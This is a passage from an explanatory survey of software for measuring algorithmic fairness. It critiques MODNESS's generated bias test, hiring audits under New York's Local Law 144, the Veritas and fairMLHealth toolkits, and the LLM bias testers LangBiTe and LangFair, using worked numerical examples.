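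The user then states the measure. For an existing measure such as statistical parity, its name is enough. For a new one, MODNESS provides building blocks such as arithmetic operations, sums, logarithms, probabilities and group sizes. Coverage is a ratio of two group sizes:

coverage = number of libraries that are unpopular and recommended / number of libraries recommended

The cost measure for wrong admissions decisions would probably fit too, since it needs only group sizes and arithmetic. Envy-freeness would be much harder to express, because no block represents one person's opinion of what another received. The last entries are the ideal value and the tolerance, which d'Aloisio and colleagues set to 1.0 and 0.2 for coverage.

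The generator now writes a Python script. For the libraries, the script converts frequency and ranking to zeros and ones. It then counts the two groups, divides one count by the other and prints the result, 0.29, followed by the word "Biased". The functions for counting groups belong to a new class that extends AIF360's ClassificationMetric. MODNESS thus automates what a programmer would otherwise do by hand to add a measure to AIF360.

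The specification for the library example is more than 100 lines long in the paper, while the script it produces has about 40. A programmer who used AIF360 directly would need only a few lines for the measure itself, plus the code that divides the libraries into groups. The specification, though longer, keeps the groups, the cut-offs and the ideal value in one place. If a domain expert wants to move the popularity cut-off from 80% to 90%, the user changes the specification and generates the script again, so the two should always match.

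The printed specification counts a library exactly at the popularity cut-off as unpopular, but the printed script counts it as popular. This difference could matter because many libraries appear in the same number of projects. Suppose that 760 of 1,000 libraries appear in fewer than five projects, 60 in exactly five and 180 in more than five. If the cut-off is the 80th percentile, it is five projects, so the specification gives 180 popular libraries and the script gives 240.

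The two scripts in the paper also use an undefined variable for the true outcomes, so neither would run as printed, though d'Aloisio and colleagues may have shortened them for publication.

### The same cases in all three tools

d'Aloisio and colleagues rebuilt their examples in FairML and MANILA and compared the results.

| Case | FairML | MANILA | MODNESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
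| German Credit | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| German Credit after mitigation | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| University admissions | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| Software libraries | Not possible | Not possible | 0.29 |
| Arduino projects, by views | Not possible | Not possible | 0.31 |
| Arduino projects, by respects | Not possible | Not possible | 0.28 |

The first four rows are similar, as they should be, because all three tools take their standard measures from AIF360. d'Aloisio and colleagues attribute the small differences to different splits between training and test data. If so, the tools did not assess the same predictions. In the admissions example with 500 women, a change from −0.15 to −0.12 would mean 15 more women admitted. A stricter test of the generated code would have given all three tools the same table of decisions, which should produce identical values.

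The paper concludes that all three tools gave the same assessment outcome in these cases, but that is doubtful for German Credit. Under the printed test, a system is biased only if its value goes beyond the tolerance of 0.2. FairML's value of −0.20 is exactly on the limit, so the system would count as fair unless the unrounded value is slightly below −0.20. With the other two tools, the same case would count as biased.

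It is also unclear which fairness measure the COMPAS row reports. The first version of the paper describes MODNESS's 0.3 as statistical parity, while the revised version calls it equalized odds, a different measure, without explaining why the value stayed the same.

The last three rows are the main evidence for MODNESS. Users cannot express coverage or the measure for the Arduino projects in FairML or MANILA, because neither tool lets them define a measure in the specification. This is an advantage over the two closest tools, but other software can also measure popularity bias. Aequitas already calculates coverage under another name. WarpRec, a library for recommender systems, measures the average number of unpopular items among each user's K recommendations. Dividing that number by K gives the average coverage, and WarpRec uses the same default popularity cut-off of 0.8.

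*FairMon* (2026), a newer tool, monitors decisions over time, including platforms' content moderation decisions in a database set up under the European Union's Digital Services Act. One specification compares how often moderation was automatic for content in different languages. The results showed that moderation of German content was almost fully automated at weekends. Someone who started from the usual datasets and their sensitive variables would be unlikely to think of this comparison.

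Developers can also use model-driven methods before there are any decisions to measure. *MBFair* (2025) describes how to look for violations of individual fairness, aiming to avoid discrimination from the start of software development.

### What the scores compare

d'Aloisio and colleagues also scored the three tools on expressiveness and automation, with one point for each feature.

| | FairML | MANILA | MODNESS |
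|---|---|---|---|
| Bias definition independent of a dataset | No | No | Yes |
| Custom metrics | No | No | Yes |
| Metric composition | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Expressiveness** | **0** | **1** | **3** |
| Publicly available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generates code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guides the user | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Automation** | **3** | **3** | **2** |

MODNESS's developers also chose these criteria. The three expressiveness features are the ones they had found missing in other tools and designed MODNESS to provide, so its score of 3 is expected. They were less partial about automation, where MODNESS comes last. Two of them, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, had also developed MANILA, so FairML is the only tool in the comparison from an outside group.

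The expressiveness scores depend heavily on the scale. In the first version of the paper, FairML and MANILA both scored 1, because any tool that could specify an analysis at all received that score. Under the revised scale, FairML scores 0 for the same ability, although its users can still choose among datasets, classifiers, mitigation methods and a fairly long list of measures.

The automation score has a different problem, because it includes a point for a public download page, which does not automate anything. Without that point, FairML and MANILA score 2 and MODNESS scores 1. The score also gives the same point for different kinds of guidance. FairML gets it for a wizard that helps users choose a measure, and MANILA gets it for preventing combinations that would not run. Only the wizard affects a decision that belongs to the domain and legal experts, and it is debatable whether automating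 that decision is an advantage.

The score also leaves out much of what FairML and MANILA automate. Both can train models and apply mitigation methods, whereas MODNESS only assesses fairness. MANILA would therefore save a developer looking for a fairer model far more work than MODNESS would, though an admissions office that has bought a finished system would have little use for training or mitigation.

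None of these evaluations tested the tools with users. This is a serious gap for MODNESS, which is mainly meant to let domain and legal experts define bias without a data scientist. D'Aloisio planned to have students, researchers and practitioners carry out one experiment in MANILA and one in Python. D'Aloisio and colleagues planned to evaluate MODNESS with users and to add a web interface and suggestions for sensitive variables and measures.

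According to the README on Ecosyste.ms, MODNESS users currently have to install Java, a version of Eclipse and two extensions, then start a second copy of Eclipse from within the first. The README's instructions for generating code start from a specification made in Eclipse's graphical editor. The README covers the text language separately and has no instructions for turning a text file into a script. A head of admissions might well be able to read the bias definition but would almost certainly need help to run it.

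### A verdict that is always "biased"

The script for the libraries calculates coverage correctly and then judges it with a faulty test. Written as a formula, the test is:

biased if |coverage| < 1.0 + 0.2

Coverage is a share of the recommended libraries, which means it can't exceed 1. Every possible value is below 1.2, so the script will label every recommender biased, even one with the specification's ideal coverage of 1.0.

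The fault is unlikely to be a misprint. The first version of the paper contains the same test, and both versions list 1.2 as the limit for coverage in their tables of results. It probably arose from the test for the university:

biased if |statistical parity difference| > 0 + 0.2

Adding the tolerance to the ideal value works here because the ideal is 0 and the bias grows as the value moves away from it. For coverage, the bias grows as the value falls, so the script reverses the comparison sign. However, it still adds the tolerance instead of subtracting it. The limit should be 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

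Neither test works for a ratio such as the women's admission rate divided by the men's, which also has an ideal value of 1. The university's ratio is 0.70. Because this is not above 1.2, the system would count as fair under the test from the admissions script, and so would a system that admitted no women. Under the test from the library script, even a ratio of 1.00 would count as biased.

A single rule would handle all of these cases:

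biased if |value − ideal value| > tolerance

The admissions difference is 0.15 from its ideal value and counts as fair. The admissions ratio is 0.30 away and coverage 0.71 away, so both count as biased. The specification contains the ideal value and the tolerance, so the generator needs no other information to apply this rule.

d'Aloisio and colleagues did not notice the fault because the recommender in their example really is biased, so the script printed the expected word. The only two systems that came out as fair, the university's and the one for German Credit after mitigation, had measures with an ideal value of 0, for which the test works. They acknowledge that the generator may make mistakes, especially with custom metrics, and as a precaution they compared their coverage with the result of the original study. The original value was 0.35, which they consider close to 0.29. But this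 comparison checks only the number, and the fault is in the verdict.

The Arduino example may contain a related mistake. D'Aloisio and colleagues write that its measure shows how much the two groups' chances of being recommended differ. By that description, a low value should indicate fairness. But the specification requires a value of at least 0.8, so 0.31 and 0.28 count as biased. Unless the calculation reverses the scale, a larger difference between the groups would make the recommender look fairer.

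### What a generator would have to know

Testing the distance from the ideal value instead would not fix the other problem with coverage, which is that its ideal value is 1.0. With the corrected test, a recommender that excluded every popular library would get a perfect result, while one that selected 20% of each group would only just pass.

A generator could expose both errors by running its script on a few invented recommenders before the user sees a result. The table below shows the results of such a test on a catalogue of 800 unpopular and 200 popular libraries, with 200 recommendations from each recommender. The last column uses an ideal value of 0.80, which corresponds to equal selection rates, and a narrower tolerance of 0.1.

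| Invented recommender | Coverage | Printed test | Ideal 1.0, tolerance 0.2 | Ideal 0.80, tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends only popular libraries | 0 | Biased | Biased | Biased |
| Selects 20% of each group | 0.80 | Biased | Fair | Fair |
| Recommends only unpopular libraries | 1.00 | Biased | Fair | Biased |

The printed test gives the same verdict in every row, so the generator should not release the script. It could detect this problem from the measure's possible range, which it could work out from the specification without any information about what fairness means in this field. The libraries in the numerator of coverage are a subset of those in the denominator, so the ratio must lie between 0 and 1, and a limit of 1.2 can never separate fair systems from biased ones.

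The wrong ideal value is harder to catch because it depends on what the experts want. The generator can calculate that unpopular libraries make up 80% of the catalogue, but 0.80 is the ideal coverage only if "fair" means equal selection rates. MODNESS stores the experts' view in the scope as an ordinary sentence, which the generator does not interpret. In this example, the experts ask for relevant libraries rather than equal selection rates, and the table has no column for relevance.

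An ideal value of 1.0 could be right for some purposes, such as a web page meant only to help programmers discover little-known libraries. A generator therefore should not reject the value automatically. It could warn that this ideal leaves no recommendations for popular libraries and prompt the domain expert to confirm it. For a new measure, it could also prompt the expert to specify whether higher values are fairer, which might have cleared up the Arduino case.

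Some errors can be found without expert judgement because they make the specification contradict itself. The MODNESS bias definition for COMPAS names non-white men as the unprivileged group and white women as the privileged one. But the printed mapping to the dataset gives the group of non-white men the values "female" and "male", and the group of white women the value "male". A program could detect this mistake because each value in the dataset refers back to a value in the bias definition, which allows the two descriptions of a group to be compared. In a handwritten script, the intended group might appear only in a comment, so a program would have no second description to check against the code.

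There is no sign of a public correction to the coverage test. The Ecosyste.ms record shows 73 code changes but no formal releases or reported issues, and the README does not mention the problem. The developers may have fixed the script without announcing it. Anyone who uses MODNESS for a new measure should check the condition just above the word "Biased" in the generated file (`PopularityBias.py` for the libraries).

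## Tools built for one field: hiring, finance and health care

MODNESS users describe the field, the groups and the outcome themselves before they measure anything. A regulator or developer can instead make some of these choices once for a whole field, and the tool then applies them. New York City did this by law for hiring software, and Singapore's financial regulator did it with a toolkit for banks and insurers. In health care, the small library fairMLHealth packages standard measures for clinical models.

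Fixed choices save work and make results easier to compare, but they don't cover harms that nobody anticipated. The most serious example is in health care, where a system that has learned to predict the wrong thing can still score perfectly on every standard measure.

### Hiring: New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants or employees up for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) prescribes the measure:

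impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

Suppose the university's 425 admissions were invitations to a job interview. The impact ratio would be 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 for women and 1.00 for men. The auditor also has to calculate the ratio for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women, and report how many people's category was unknown.

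An impact ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In one of the worked examples in the city's rule, a "culture fit" score has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and the employer would satisfy the audit requirement by publishing it. The department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* says people can report a missing audit, a missing summary or a missing notice to candidates, but it doesn't list a low ratio.

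A pass mark of 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, would have its own problems. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, explain that the rule is not the legal definition of discrimination and that courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. They also consider it a crude measure that flags some harmless practices and misses some harmful ones.

For tools that give scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The resulting impact ratio can differ greatly from the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off, which is 0.70 in this example. If the 425 people selected were the highest scorers among the 1,000 applicants, the next 75 also score above the median. If those 75 are all women, 250 women and 250 men score above the median, and the impact ratio is 1.00. If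 they are all men, it is 175 / 325 = 0.54. A candidate could not work out the ratio at the actual cut-off from either figure alone.

Small categories are also a problem, because a single selection can change their ratios substantially. In the rule's example of a tool that selects candidates, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, which gave them a ratio of 0.789, the only one below 0.8. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor could also leave this ratio out, because the rule lets auditors exclude any category with less than 2% of the data.

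### What the audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios were always for a racial category or a combination of race and sex.

Although the formula seems simple, 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which it does not allow. Auditors had compared groups with something other than the most selected category, often because they disagreed about which groups to include. A shared program would have prevented much of this, but it would not have prevented the use of invented test data. Some audits used scores from a random number generator, so the resulting ratios were unrelated to how the tool treats applicants.

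Missing data was the more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all x unknown applicants belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either none or all of them:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

With 50 extra applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate in the example could be anywhere from 175 / 550 = 0.32 to 225 / 550 = 0.41. The impact ratio would then lie between 0.64 and 0.82, so the system might pass or fail the four-fifths rule. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios in the real audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

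Even with complete data, the audit would miss some harms, because it does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy and does not measure whether the people selected are qualified. Suppose another tool selects 200 women and 200 men, for an impact ratio of 1.00. The women selected include 100 of the 200 qualified women in the pool, and the men selected include 200 of the 300 qualified men. A qualified woman then has a 50% chance of being selected and a qualified man a 67% chance, but the published summary would show no disparity between women and men.

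### audit-AI: hiring conventions in a general library

The company pymetrics, which sells hiring assessments, released a Python library called audit-AI in May 2018, five years before enforcement of Local Law 144 began. Its main measure is the bias ratio, the pass rate of the lowest-passing group divided by that of the highest-passing group. The user supplies a column of groups and the model's results:

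```
bias_test_check(labels=df['gender'], results=y_pred, category='Gender')
```

The library then prints which tests the model passes. pymetrics' *audit-AI* gives an example with four ethnic groups of 1,000 people each, in which 250, 270, 240 and 260 people pass. The bias ratio is 0.24 / 0.27 = 0.889, above four-fifths. A chi-squared test, which estimates how likely such differences are to arise by chance, gives a p-value of about 0.45, far above the usual limit of 0.05.

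Most of the libraries in earlier sections do not report a significance test alongside the ratio, but hiring shows why one is useful. If an employer selects 7 of 20 women and 10 of 20 men, the ratio is 0.70, as in the university example, but the p-value is 0.34, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If a very large employer selects 49,000 of 100,000 women and 50,000 of 100,000 men, the ratio is 0.98, which is close to parity, but the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. An employer needs both results and still has to decide what to do when they conflict.

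audit-AI can also plot the tests at different cut-offs, which would have exposed the problem with the median. Another of its tests compares groups across regions or periods, much like comparing admissions within programmes in the Berkeley case. What it lacks is a way to state a new measure. Its documentation also calls the four-fifths rule a legal requirement, the very mistake that Raghavan and Kim warn about. SolasAI, another library for measuring disparities, avoids this by recommending no threshold and telling users to consult their lawyers or compliance staff.

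The latest version of audit-AI, 0.1.1, appears to date from 2020. It does not produce the combined categories that New York later required, although a user could create a column for them. pymetrics, now part of the hiring company Harver, had an outside auditor, BABL AI, examine its own platform. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) covers pymetrics' governance and risk assessment as well as disparate impact, which shows that an auditor can examine more than the prescribed ratio.

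### Where the hiring rules stand

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The rest may not have broken the law, since an employer is exempt if the tool's output counts for no more than some other criterion and does not overrule people's conclusions, and employers judge for themselves whether they meet those conditions.

Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of the city's work that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. City staff had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department is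 taking a tougher line on business in general under a new commissioner, and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

Other states have not copied the fixed measure. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, compare New York with Connecticut and Illinois. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies mainly on notices. Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment since January 2026. It also forbids using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. An impact ratio cannot show whether a tool used zip codes this way, because the ratio depends on the tool's decisions, not its inputs.

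Federal policy is moving away from statistical tests. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*), and a ratio alone is poor evidence of intent.

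New York's formula is in the city's own rule, so it would still apply without the federal guidelines. But the rule takes its categories from the EEO-1, a federal report on workforce demographics, and in July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to propose ending that report. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged readers to oppose the change. If the report ends, the city may have to write its own list of groups.

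### Finance: the Veritas toolkit

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published non-binding principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. Veritas, an industry consortium led by the Authority, turned the fairness principles into an assessment method and released an open-source Python toolkit in February 2022. Version 2.0, released in June 2023, extended the method to the other principles. In November 2025 the Authority proposed wider guidelines on how financial institutions should manage AI risk.

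Veritas sets out a process for banks to follow, unlike New York, which prescribes a number. A bank first describes the system's objectives, the people it may put at risk and the possible harms and benefits. The bank then checks the data and model for unintended bias, measures any disadvantage, justifies its use of personal attributes and plans how to monitor the system. The first step is close to a domain bias model, but it is written in a document, and the software computes only what the data scientist enters.

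The first version of the toolkit had separate modules for credit scoring and customer marketing. In both, the user can choose a fairness measure or have the toolkit select one based on the user's answers about who the bank is worried about, whether benefits or harms matter more, and how large the impact is. The user also sets the threshold, for example 80%.

In credit scoring, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The admissions example avoided this problem by assuming that everyone's qualifications were known. Suppose 1,000 women apply for loans, the bank approves 600, and 570 repay. Every woman the bank knows to be creditworthy got a loan, so the true positive rate looks like 100%. If the bank assumes that 10% of all the women who applied would have defaulted, 900 were creditworthy and the rate is 570 / 900 = 63%. If it assumes 30%, the rate is 570 / 700 = 81%.

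The credit scoring module has inputs for the number of applicants and the assumed default rate in each group. A general library could do the same arithmetic, but its user would first have to realise that rejected applicants were missing from the data. The module's user still has to choose the assumed default rate, and a bank that wants a good result has a reason to choose a high one for the group it rejects most.

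In marketing, Veritas ties fairness to a business objective through uplift, the increase in a customer's chance of buying that results from contacting them. Suppose contacting a customer about a loan costs $20 and a sale brings in $200. Contacting a customer is then profitable only if the uplift is more than 10 percentage points. If contact raises younger customers' chance of buying from 5% to 20%, the bank gains an average of $10 per contact. If it raises older customers' chance from 30% to 35%, the bank loses an average of $10 per contact. A bank that maximises profit will therefore contact only younger customers, even though older ones are more likely to buy.

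Under statistical parity, this would count as extreme bias. It is less clear that it harms older customers, because many of them find the loan without help, and some of the people the bank contacts will apply and be turned down. The toolkit therefore has separate measures for the benefit of getting the product and the harm of rejection. It can also show how a performance measure and a fairness measure change as the cut-off moves, so managers can see how much performance they would lose with a fairer cut-off.

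Users can add their own measures to Veritas only by writing code that extends a class in the package. The toolkit then treats the new measure like a built-in one. In this respect Veritas is closer to Fairlearn than to New York's rule. The drawback is that two banks can choose different measures for similar systems, and each bank largely assesses itself.

### Health care: when the target is wrong

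KenSci, a health care analytics company, released fairMLHealth in 2020 and became part of the consulting company Tegria in 2021. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) found few open-source fairness tools for a specific field, and fairMLHealth is one of them. The library computes standard group fairness measures, most of which are also in AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. It also marks values outside preset ranges and breaks down a model's performance by patient group. Its tutorials use hospital data, for example to predict how long patients will stay.

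None of these measures captures a better-known problem in health care, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described in *Science* in 2019. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of their care. Less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost.

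A hypothetical example shows why a toolkit would miss this. The system predicts cost without error and selects everyone whose cost will be high.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High need | 200 | 300 |
| High need and high cost | 180 | 180 |
| High cost without high need | 0 | 0 |
| Selected | 180 | 180 |
| True positive rate, with cost as the true outcome | 100% | 100% |
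| True positive rate, with need as the true outcome | 90% | 60% |

The system selects 18% of each group and makes no errors about cost, so it exactly meets all three group criteria from the first section. But 120 patients in group B need help and do not get it, compared with 20 in group A.

When cost serves as the true outcome, the formulas do not include need. The number of patients in group B with unmet need could double without changing any result. Setting a stricter tolerance or combining several measures would not help, because none of the measures depends on need.

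The right measure is easy to calculate once somebody has recorded need. In Fairlearn, the data scientist would pass in the need column instead of the cost column as the true labels, and MetricFrame would return 90% and 60%. General libraries and fairMLHealth handle this problem badly because they accept whatever column the user supplies as the true labels. A clinician is much more likely than a program to detect that cost is being wrongly treated as illness.

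Need is also hard to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues used the number of active chronic conditions, along with test results such as blood pressure. But a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so a count of diagnoses can have some of the same bias as the cost data. Test results are also missing for patients who were never tested. Still, when the researchers and the algorithm's developer changed the target from cost to a combination of health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

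### What each field had to add

| Choice | Hiring: Local Law 144 | Finance: Veritas | Health care: the extra-care programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Fixed list of sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations | Chosen and justified by the bank | Race, in the 2019 study |
| Positive outcome | Selection, or a score above the median | A loan, or a useful marketing offer | A place in the programme |
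| Measure | Impact ratio | Chosen through questions, or by the user | Share of patients in need who get a place |
| Threshold | None in the law; audit-AI uses 0.8 | Set by the bank | No agreed value |
| True outcome | Not used | Repayment, unknown for rejected applicants | Need, for which cost was a poor substitute |

New York's choices are the easiest to automate, since almost everything in its column is fixed, but also the easiest to misapply elsewhere. In the health care example, both groups have the same selection rate, so the impact ratio is 1.00 and an auditor would find no disparity to report.

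audit-AI's developers did intend it for other fields. VentureBeat's *Pymetrics open sources Audit AI, an algorithm bias detection tool* quotes the company's lead data scientist saying that it can take the output of almost any machine-learning technique. For the software libraries it would return the same ratio of 0.10 as in the FairBench example, a clear failure, but the limit of 0.8 comes from US hiring guidelines and nobody has argued that it suits software.

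It can also be unclear which outcome counts as "passing". One possible use that pymetrics lists is predicting the cost of a home loan, where a high value is bad for the borrower. Suppose 10% of one group and 5% of another get an expensive loan. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.50 if "passing" means getting an expensive loan, and 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95 if it means avoiding one. This problem rarely comes up in hiring, because being selected is clearly the good outcome.

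Parts of Veritas would transfer better to university admissions. A university has no use for expected profit per contact, but like a bank, it does not know how the applicants it rejected would have done. If the admissions office defines "qualified" as going on to graduate, it cannot tell which of the 575 people it turned away were qualified, so its true positive rate of 0.80 would depend on a guess about them. A data scientist who used the credit scoring module would at least have to write that guess down.

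## Tools for systems built on language models

The tools described so far measure the fairness of decisions, such as whether a university admits an applicant. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) note in *LangFair* that the same measures apply when a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, classifies people, for example as admitted or rejected, as long as someone can match each input to a group.

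Suppose the university also runs a chatbot that suggests degree subjects to prospective students. Its answers are paragraphs, so there is no single positive outcome to count. It would be a problem if the chatbot mostly suggested nursing to women and physics to men, even though neither suggestion is worse than the other. There is also no gender column. Students may mention their gender, reveal it through a name or leave it out, and the chatbot may bring it up unprompted. An answer can also do harm without affecting anyone's chances of a place, for example by demeaning a group.

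The chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* that this variation makes statistics for whole groups hard to collect and interpret. They instead compare the answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention.

LangBiTe tests a model with questions for which the user has defined acceptable answers. LangFair runs prompts taken from the user's own application and scores the text of the responses.

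### LangBiTe: a concern and the answers that pass

Morales, Clarisó and Cabot (2024), in *A DSL for Testing LLMs for Fairness and Bias*, present LangBiTe as a domain-specific language with a program that runs the tests. For the university's chatbot, a requirement might contain the following, in simplified notation:

```
concern:      gender discrimination
communities:  men, women
rationale:    advice must not rest on gender stereotypes
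tolerance:    95%
delta:        5 percentage points
```

Here "tolerance" means the minimum share of tests that the model must pass, so a higher value is stricter. The delta is closer to what "tolerance" means in other tools, because it limits how far numerical answers may differ between communities. The rationale is free text that records the reason for a requirement alongside it and does not affect the tests. MODNESS has no field for such reasons.

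LangBiTe generates tests from templates, each with an oracle that determines which answers pass. In the paper's example, the template is `Are {GENDER1} smarter than {GENDER2}?` and the expected answer is "No". LangBiTe replaces the placeholders with communities to get two prompts, "Are women smarter than men?" and "Are men smarter than women?", and sends both to the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "No" to both, so it passed the test with a pass rate of 100%, above the required 95%.

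With one template, the pass rate can only be 0% or 100%. The user needs at least 20 templates for a tolerance of 95% to allow a single failure. A model that answered "No" to everything would pass this test, so the user should include questions where the right answer is "Yes", such as whether people of every sexual orientation should have the same marriage rights.

The number of prompts grows quickly with the number of communities. If a template has p placeholders and the user lists n communities, the number of prompts is:

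n! / (n − p)!

Five religions and two placeholders give 20 prompts. *Mind the Language Gap* (Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on LangBiTe, gives a formula that yields only 10 because it ignores the order of the communities. Order matters, though, because a model could deny that women are smarter than men but agree that men are smarter than women.

Some questions have no fixed right answer. In one template, the model estimates how likely a person of a given religion is to be arrested, and the oracle checks only that the answers are similar across religions. If they are 2%, 3% and 6%, the model passes with a delta of 5 because the largest gap is four percentage points, even though the highest probability is three times the lowest. The difference test had the same weakness for a very selective university.

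### What the leaderboard scores mean

The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology used LangBiTe to build a public leaderboard. Its staff wrote seven requirements covering 41 communities, and LangBiTe ran 316 templates on each model in under an hour. The paper mentions 16 models, but its table lists 17. All of them are now old, so the scores are more useful for understanding the method than for choosing a model. The table below shows the share of tests that each of four models passed.

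| Model | Religion | Sexism | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 97% | 41% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92% | 56% | 3% |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 62% | 100% | 3% |
| Falcon 7B | 0% | 27% | 32% |

The printed requirement for religion sets a tolerance of 90%, which only Llama 2 70B Chat meets. But Morales and colleagues highlight every score above 75% as a success, so GPT-4 and a smaller Llama model are highlighted too. Anyone who chose a model by the highlighting would be using a weaker standard than the specification sets.

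Falcon 7B has the second-best score for politics and the worst for religion. This may reflect the oracles more than the model. A rambling answer could pass most of the political tests, which require the model not to take a side, but would fail many of the others, which require a particular word, even if it showed no prejudice. Buscemi and colleagues add that the political templates centre on the United States and may not reveal much about political bias elsewhere.

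LangBiTe can use a second language model to review answers that failed because of their wording. This second model reviews only failures, so it can raise a score but never lower one. An answer such as "No doubt about it" might wrongly pass the first check because it contains "No", and the second model would not review it. The second model also passes refusals that show no explicit bias, so a chatbot that helped Christian students but refused to discuss the same question with Muslim students could do well on some tests.

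Buscemi and colleagues extended LangBiTe with automatic translation and paraphrasing, and tested four models in six languages. The two best models passed about 75% of the tests overall, and scores were lowest in Luxembourgish. The paper concludes that models are more biased in languages with little training data. However, the researchers compared the machine translations with human ones only for English, Spanish and Catalan, so some of the Luxembourgish failures could come from poor translations of the questions or expected answers. In 14% of the combinations of language and concern, more than 10% of the answers were discarded because LangBiTe could not process them.

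### LangFair: measures for a stated use

LangFair is a Python library from developers at the health care company CVS Health. Many earlier tests put a fixed set of questions to every model. LangFair users instead supply a sample of prompts from their own application. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, sets out three questions for choosing the measures:

- Does the model write free text, sort inputs into categories or recommend items?
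- Do the prompts mention a protected attribute, such as gender?
- What do the people responsible consider fair? For example, should the answer stay the same whichever group the prompt mentions?

The university's chatbot writes free text, so the framework selects measures of toxicity and stereotypes. If students mention their gender and the advice should not depend on it, the framework adds counterfactual measures, which compare the answers to two versions of a prompt that differ only in the gender mentioned. A medical chatbot may need to give women and men different advice about cancer screening, so its assessment would omit the counterfactual measures.

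| Family | Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic fraction | Share of answers that a classifier scores 0.5 or higher for toxicity |
| Stereotypes | Stereotype fraction | The same, with a classifier for stereotypes |
| Stereotypes | Co-occurrence bias | Whether stereotyped words appear more often near words for one group than near words for another |
| Counterfactual | Sentiment parity | How far the answers for two groups differ in positive or negative tone |
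| Counterfactual | Text similarity | How much paired answers overlap in wording or meaning |

One of the text similarity measures, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both answers. Write r₁ and r₂ for that series' share of the words in each answer:

similarity = 2 × r₁ × r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

"You should study physics" and "You should study nursing" share three of their four words, so their similarity is 0.75. "You should study physics" and "Physics would suit you well" give the same advice, but the two words they share appear in reverse order, so only one counts and the similarity is 2 × 0.25 × 0.20 / 0.45 = 0.22. By this measure, the pair with different advice looks much fairer. LangFair also has a measure that compares meaning, which should handle the second pair better.

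A class called AutoEval runs the whole procedure for free text. It looks for words that refer to gender or race, swaps them to create the second version of each prompt, collects the answers and computes the measures. According to the software paper, AutoEval selects measures by whether the prompts mention a protected attribute. It does not check whether the answers should be the same, so for the medical chatbot it would compute the counterfactual measures that Bouchard's own framework leaves out. A word list can also miss indirect signs of gender, such as a student's first name or school.

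### What LangFair's tests found

Bouchard tested five models on five sets of prompts and collected about 25,000 answers for each combination. The results for GPT-4o are as follows.

| Prompts | Toxic answers | Stereotyped answers | Similarity in meaning of paired answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a text likely to lead to toxic output | 18.1% | 8.2% | 0.61 |
| Continue a harmless text | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.64 |
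| Summarise a conversation | 0.0% | 8.9% | 0.90 |
| Agree or disagree with a gender stereotype | 0.4% | 11.8% | 0.65 |
| Complete a sentence such as "The man should work as a..." | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.57 |

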